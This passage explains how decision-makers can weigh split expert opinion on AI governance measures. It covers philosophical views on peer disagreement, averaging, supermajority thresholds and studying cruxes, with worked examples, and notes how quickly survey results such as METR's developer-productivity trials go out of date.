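A sensible order is to survey people briefly on a long list of measures, pick out the ones that divide them, and work backwards on those. People who start with their own plan can work backwards first, then survey others on the two or three premises essential to the plan.

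### When equally good judges disagree

Decision-makers often have their own view before seeing the survey. Philosophers have studied what people should do when they learn that an *epistemic peer*, someone with equally good evidence and judgement, disagrees with them.

David Christensen gives the example of two friends who work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45, and each knows that the other is just as good at such sums. Adam Elga defends the *equal weight* view, under which neither friend should favour an answer just because it is their own. If one expert puts the chance that a chip agreement helps at 80 percent and a peer puts it at 30, both should move to 55 under the simplest version of this view.

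On a *steadfast* view, a person who assessed the reasons correctly can keep their conclusion when a peer disagrees. Thomas Kelly has argued that the evidence for a conclusion does not become weaker because someone else misjudged it. If the expert who said 80 percent had noticed a real flaw in the peer's argument, moving to 55 would mean ignoring that flaw. But a person who is mistaken usually feels just as sure of having found a flaw.

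Kelly later defended a position between these two, the *total evidence* view, on which both the original reasons and other people's opinions about them count. How far someone should move depends on how strong the reasons are and how many people have judged them independently. If the friend's share comes to $450, more than the whole bill, it is reasonable to move very little towards that figure. Likewise, an expert with a clear count of hidden data centres can reasonably move less than one with a hunch about Chinese politics.

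It may be unclear who counts as a peer. Elga points out that people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions too, so each may already think the other's judgement poor. The same is true of people sceptical of AI risk and people worried about it. But anyone could use this reasoning to dismiss every opponent. Christensen's remedy is to judge the other person's reliability on grounds that don't depend on the dispute. Short-term accuracy was one such ground in the 2022 tournament, and it gave neither side a reason to think the other less reliable.

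In practice, people don't seem to give their opponents' views as much weight as their own. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the same tournament, neither specialists nor superforecasters materially changed the other group's views in four months of discussion, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

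The three views lead to different advice mainly when the person using the survey has studied the measure. An official who has spent one afternoon on chip controls has few reasons of their own and should rely heavily on the panel. Muehlhauser's statement that Open Philanthropy could act on good reasons of its own without expert consensus is easier to justify on the steadfast or total evidence view. Even on those views, if 40 percent of a knowledgeable panel expects harm, that is a reason to recheck the argument before spending a large sum on the measure.

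### Three ways to decide when experts split

Suppose 70 percent of experts expect a measure to bring a gain of 1 unit, and 30 percent expect a loss of 4. The average is

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−4) = −0.5

A decision-maker who goes by the average rejects the measure, although most of the panel is in favour.

This calculation treats the share of experts on each side as the probability that they are right, which may be too cautious or not cautious enough, depending on how correlated the experts' errors are. With losses four times as large as gains, the measure is worth taking only if the majority who favor it have more than an 80 percent chance of being right. Suppose 100 experts split 70 to 30 and each is right 60 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the margin of 40 puts the odds that the majority is right at 1.5⁴⁰, or about 11 million to 1, and the decision-maker should go ahead.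 If their errors are so correlated that the 100 experts are worth only five independent opinions, the margin shrinks to about two and the odds to 1.5², or 2.25 to 1. The majority then has a 69 percent chance of being right, and the measure is not worth taking.

*Averaging* takes the size of a harm into account, which a simple vote does not. It suits a funder with many small grants, since gains on some can make up for losses on others. Its main weakness is that a few extreme answers can shift it a lot. One supporter could raise the average in the example to zero by reporting a gain of 51 instead of 1, and one opponent could lower it to −1.5 by reporting a loss of 104 instead of 4. The median is much harder to manipulate, but here it is +1, which leaves out the expected harm. Publishing the average with and without the most extreme answers would show readers how much those answers affect it.

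*Requiring a supermajority* protects against acting on a narrow lead that may be due to chance or to who was on the panel. A government can announce the threshold in advance, and one person's exaggeration won't affect the result. If *G* is the gain and *L* the loss, and the shares are treated as probabilities, the threshold should be *L* ÷ (*L* + *G*), which is 80 percent in the example. Using the same threshold for every measure would be a mistake. If the possible gain is 4 and the possible loss is 1, the threshold should be 20 percent, and requiring 80 percent would block the measure at a 50–50 split, when its expected value is +1.5. Supermajority rules also favour current policy, which is a poor default if current policy is dangerous.

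*Studying the crux first* makes sense when the split depends on something that researchers can find out. Without a study, the decision-maker in the example rejects the measure and gets 0. A study that always revealed the truth would allow the decision-maker to go ahead only when the measure helps, for an expected value of 0.7. Real studies are less reliable. If a study gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, whether the measure helps or harms, its value is

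0.7 × 0.8 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 4 = 0.32

If the study is less than about 63 percent accurate, it cannot change the decision, because even a favourable result would not justify going ahead. The adversarial collaboration on AI risk suggests that a study may settle little, since even its best cruxes were expected to close only a small part of the gap between the two sides. A narrower factual question, such as whether inspectors can detect undeclared chips, may be easier to settle.

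Waiting for a study can also reduce a measure's benefit. If a perfectly reliable study costs 0.2 units, it is still worthwhile as long as at least 29 percent of the benefit remains afterward (0.2 ÷ 0.7). An agreement that has to be in place before companies automate AI research might retain less than that. In such cases, a government can sometimes act on a smaller scale, for example by registering large training runs for two years while it studies whether to license them. This works only if the smaller measure is easy to reverse and doesn't itself cause the feared harm, such as driving developers abroad.

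Averaging the panel's answers is a reasonable starting point when the possible losses are modest and recoverable. A high threshold is easier to justify for measures that could do severe and lasting harm. Study should come first when a specific, answerable question explains most of the panel's disagreement and there is time to answer it.

### How quickly results go out of date

An answer about whether AI helps or harms can become doubtful within a year. The METR trial that found a slowdown used tools from February to June 2025, and METR began a larger experiment that August. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut task time by 18 percent for developers who had also taken part in the first trial and by 4 percent for new recruits, though both confidence intervals included zero. Many developers refused to take part or held back tasks because they did not want to work without AI, which probably hid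 some of the benefit. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase. Someone who quoted the 2025 result in 2026 as a fact about current tools could have had the direction of the effect wrong.

Answers to surveys on governance measures depend on AI's abilities in the same way. An expert who opposed licensing in 2022 because dangerous systems seemed far off might support it now without having changed any view about licensing itself. Other parts of an answer stay relevant for longer. How much a person values safety relative to freedom may hardly change in ten years, and the claim that a ban in one country can push work abroad doesn't depend on how capable the latest models are.

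Organisers can help readers judge whether an answer is out of date by asking experts what it depends on. If most supporters of a compute threshold say they assume that training a dangerous model will cost at least $100 million until 2030, readers will know to discard the result if the cost falls below that sooner. For answers that depend on current capabilities, it would be prudent to ask a few of the same experts again every year and after any major incident or jump in capabilities.
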